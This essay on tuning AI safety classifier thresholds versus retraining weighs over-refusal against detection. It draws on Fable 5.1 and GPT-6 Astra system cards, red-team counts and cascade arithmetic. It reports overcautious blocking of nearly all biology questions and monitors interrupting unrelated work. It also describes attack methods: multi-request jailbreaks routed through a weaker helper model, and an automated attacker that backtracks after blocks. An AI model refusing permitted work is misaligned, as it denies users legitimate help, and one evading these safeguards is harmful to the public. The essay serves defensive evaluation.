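Retraining can separate harmful prompts from benign ones that used to score alike, which a new threshold can't do. The clearest public example concerns over-refusal. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic (2026) reports launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks it rewrote the rules to exempt harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

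A higher threshold could have achieved the same 85% reduction within minutes, but probably by letting more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no detection rate. It changed the rules at the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction comes from better classification and how much from a more permissive policy.

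Retraining also addresses newly found attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model itself against an automated attacker. The share of prompt injections it resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, an attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 tries would have fallen from 98% to 19%. However, the attacker in this test belonged to the same programme that supplied the training attacks, so a different attacker might do better.

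### Accounts, repeated attempts and human review

A score based on one prompt can't account for who sent it or what they asked before. A security engineer and a criminal may send the same request, and any threshold on that score will then treat them the same way. OpenAI deals with this partly through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for vetted organisations. Astra completed 2.4% of one type of defensive security task under the ordinary safeguards and 92% inside the programme. Over-refusal of these users fell because OpenAI had vetted their organisations, not because it scored their prompts better.

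For accounts that look risky, OpenAI switches on a stricter refusal boundary that it trained into the model, and its monitors use more context. These measures are aimed at attacks spread over several requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs, a testing company, used such attacks during about 74 hours of testing Fable 5.1. In four sessions, the testers reached their goal only with help from a second, weaker model, and Anthropic judged that its policy allowed each individual request to Fable 5.1. If that judgement is right, a perfect classifier of single requests would have let them all through.

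Bans and limits on attempts target attackers who keep trying. The earlier calculation of account bans showed that even a small risk of a ban after each refusal makes a long search hard to finish on one account. OpenAI relies on similar reasoning for biology, where it expects a dangerous user to need repeated, tailored help. But it calls this a hypothesis and does not report how many determined attackers give up or open another account.

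Human review is for cases that the software can't settle, and it depends on a threshold to keep the number of cases manageable. In a service with a million exchanges a day, Anthropic's probe would escalate 55,000, too many for people to read. The final system would refuse 500, which a team could review. OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra for misaligned actions pages staff who can stop a task. For the external version, OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes.

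These monitors also cause over-refusal. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, OpenAI acknowledged before Astra's release that the monitors would sometimes interrupt work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users can review the flagged action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops.

### Figures from September 2026

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's own refusals without its separate classifiers. The model refused none of the benign prompts and gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful ones. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's chat service raised over-refusal to 0.34% and the harmless-response rate to 99.53%. The system prompt was therefore a very effective post-hoc correction on these prompts, with little added over-refusal, but Anthropic's test doesn't show whether this benefit would hold against an adaptive attacker.

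OpenAI reports a less favourable trade-off for Astra's refusals in biology, again measured without the monitors. Astra's safety score was 0.998 on severe requests, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.970 on dual-use requests, up from 0.911. Its score for not over-refusing benign requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. If the score is a simple proportion, however, over-refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

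Three companies red-teamed Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on two of 200 queries, both dual-use. In an internal test, Anthropic gives an automated attacker 400 calls, tells it when the safeguards block it, and lets it go back to an earlier point in the conversation. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5 in this test. Anthropic concludes that getting past the safeguards is extremely difficult, "though not impossible".

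These 74 hours of adaptive testing are more than any of the lightweight corrections has had. But they are far fewer than the 1,736 hours that Cunningham and colleagues report, and a tiny fraction of the time attackers can spend after a public release.

### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI publishes only a summary of its safeguards report because the full version contains details that could help attackers. Sharma and colleagues withhold some details for the same reason. This is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from refitting a threshold or repeating a test on the same version of the system.

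The traffic behind the refusal rates is also private. A rate of 0.05% is negligible for most users but could be much higher for those who ask about a particular subject. If one exchange in 100 concerned biology and all the refusals fell there, 5% of biology exchanges would end in a refusal. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' false positives were more noticeable on chemistry questions.

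Outside testers can measure the public product, but its safeguards make the underlying model harder to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards intervened. A tester without special access can't see how the underlying model would have answered the blocked questions, or how close each one came to the threshold.

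### The threshold inside the larger system

RISA's over-refusal rate on *XSTest* can't be compared with the 0.05% of real traffic that Anthropic's cascade refused, because the *XSTest* prompts are meant to provoke refusals. The Gemini tests are the closest to a fair comparison, since the same rule set every probe's threshold. In those tests, a better probe design cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 3.0% with almost no extra compute. No threshold for the old probe could have reduced misses that much without flagging a great many harmless prompts.

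| | New threshold or rescaling | Layered safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | almost none | 23.7% in 2025, about 1% in 2026 |
| Time to adjust | minutes, given labelled prompts | several weeks for Fable 5's biology classifier |
| Over-refusal | falls at the expense of detection | can fall without that expense if the ranking improves |
| Adaptive attack | leaves the attacker's best prompt as good as before | one high-risk break in about 1,736 hours for Anthropic's cascade |

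Changing a threshold is faster than retraining a classifier, so when someone finds a new attack, an operator can tighten the threshold the same day and accept more over-refusal until a retrained classifier is ready. This works only if the attack's scores are close enough to the old threshold for the tighter one to catch them.

A threshold also decides what reaches the second stage of a cascade. If s₁ and s₂ are the two stages' scores and t₁ and t₂ their thresholds, then

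true-positive rate = P(s₁ ≥ t₁) × P(s₂ ≥ t₂, given s₁ ≥ t₁)

where both probabilities are for harmful exchanges. If the first stage escalates 99% of them and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 94%. If an attacker gets the first figure down to 50%, the system can't catch more than half, however good the second stage is.

Operators can set t₁ low because a false positive at the first stage uses extra computing but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. If a model update raised the probe's scores and tripled escalations from 5.5% to 16.5%, the operator would pay more for computing, but the second stage could still clear most of the extra exchanges. A drop in scores would be much more dangerous, because harmful exchanges would skip the second stage and lower costs might be the only visible sign.
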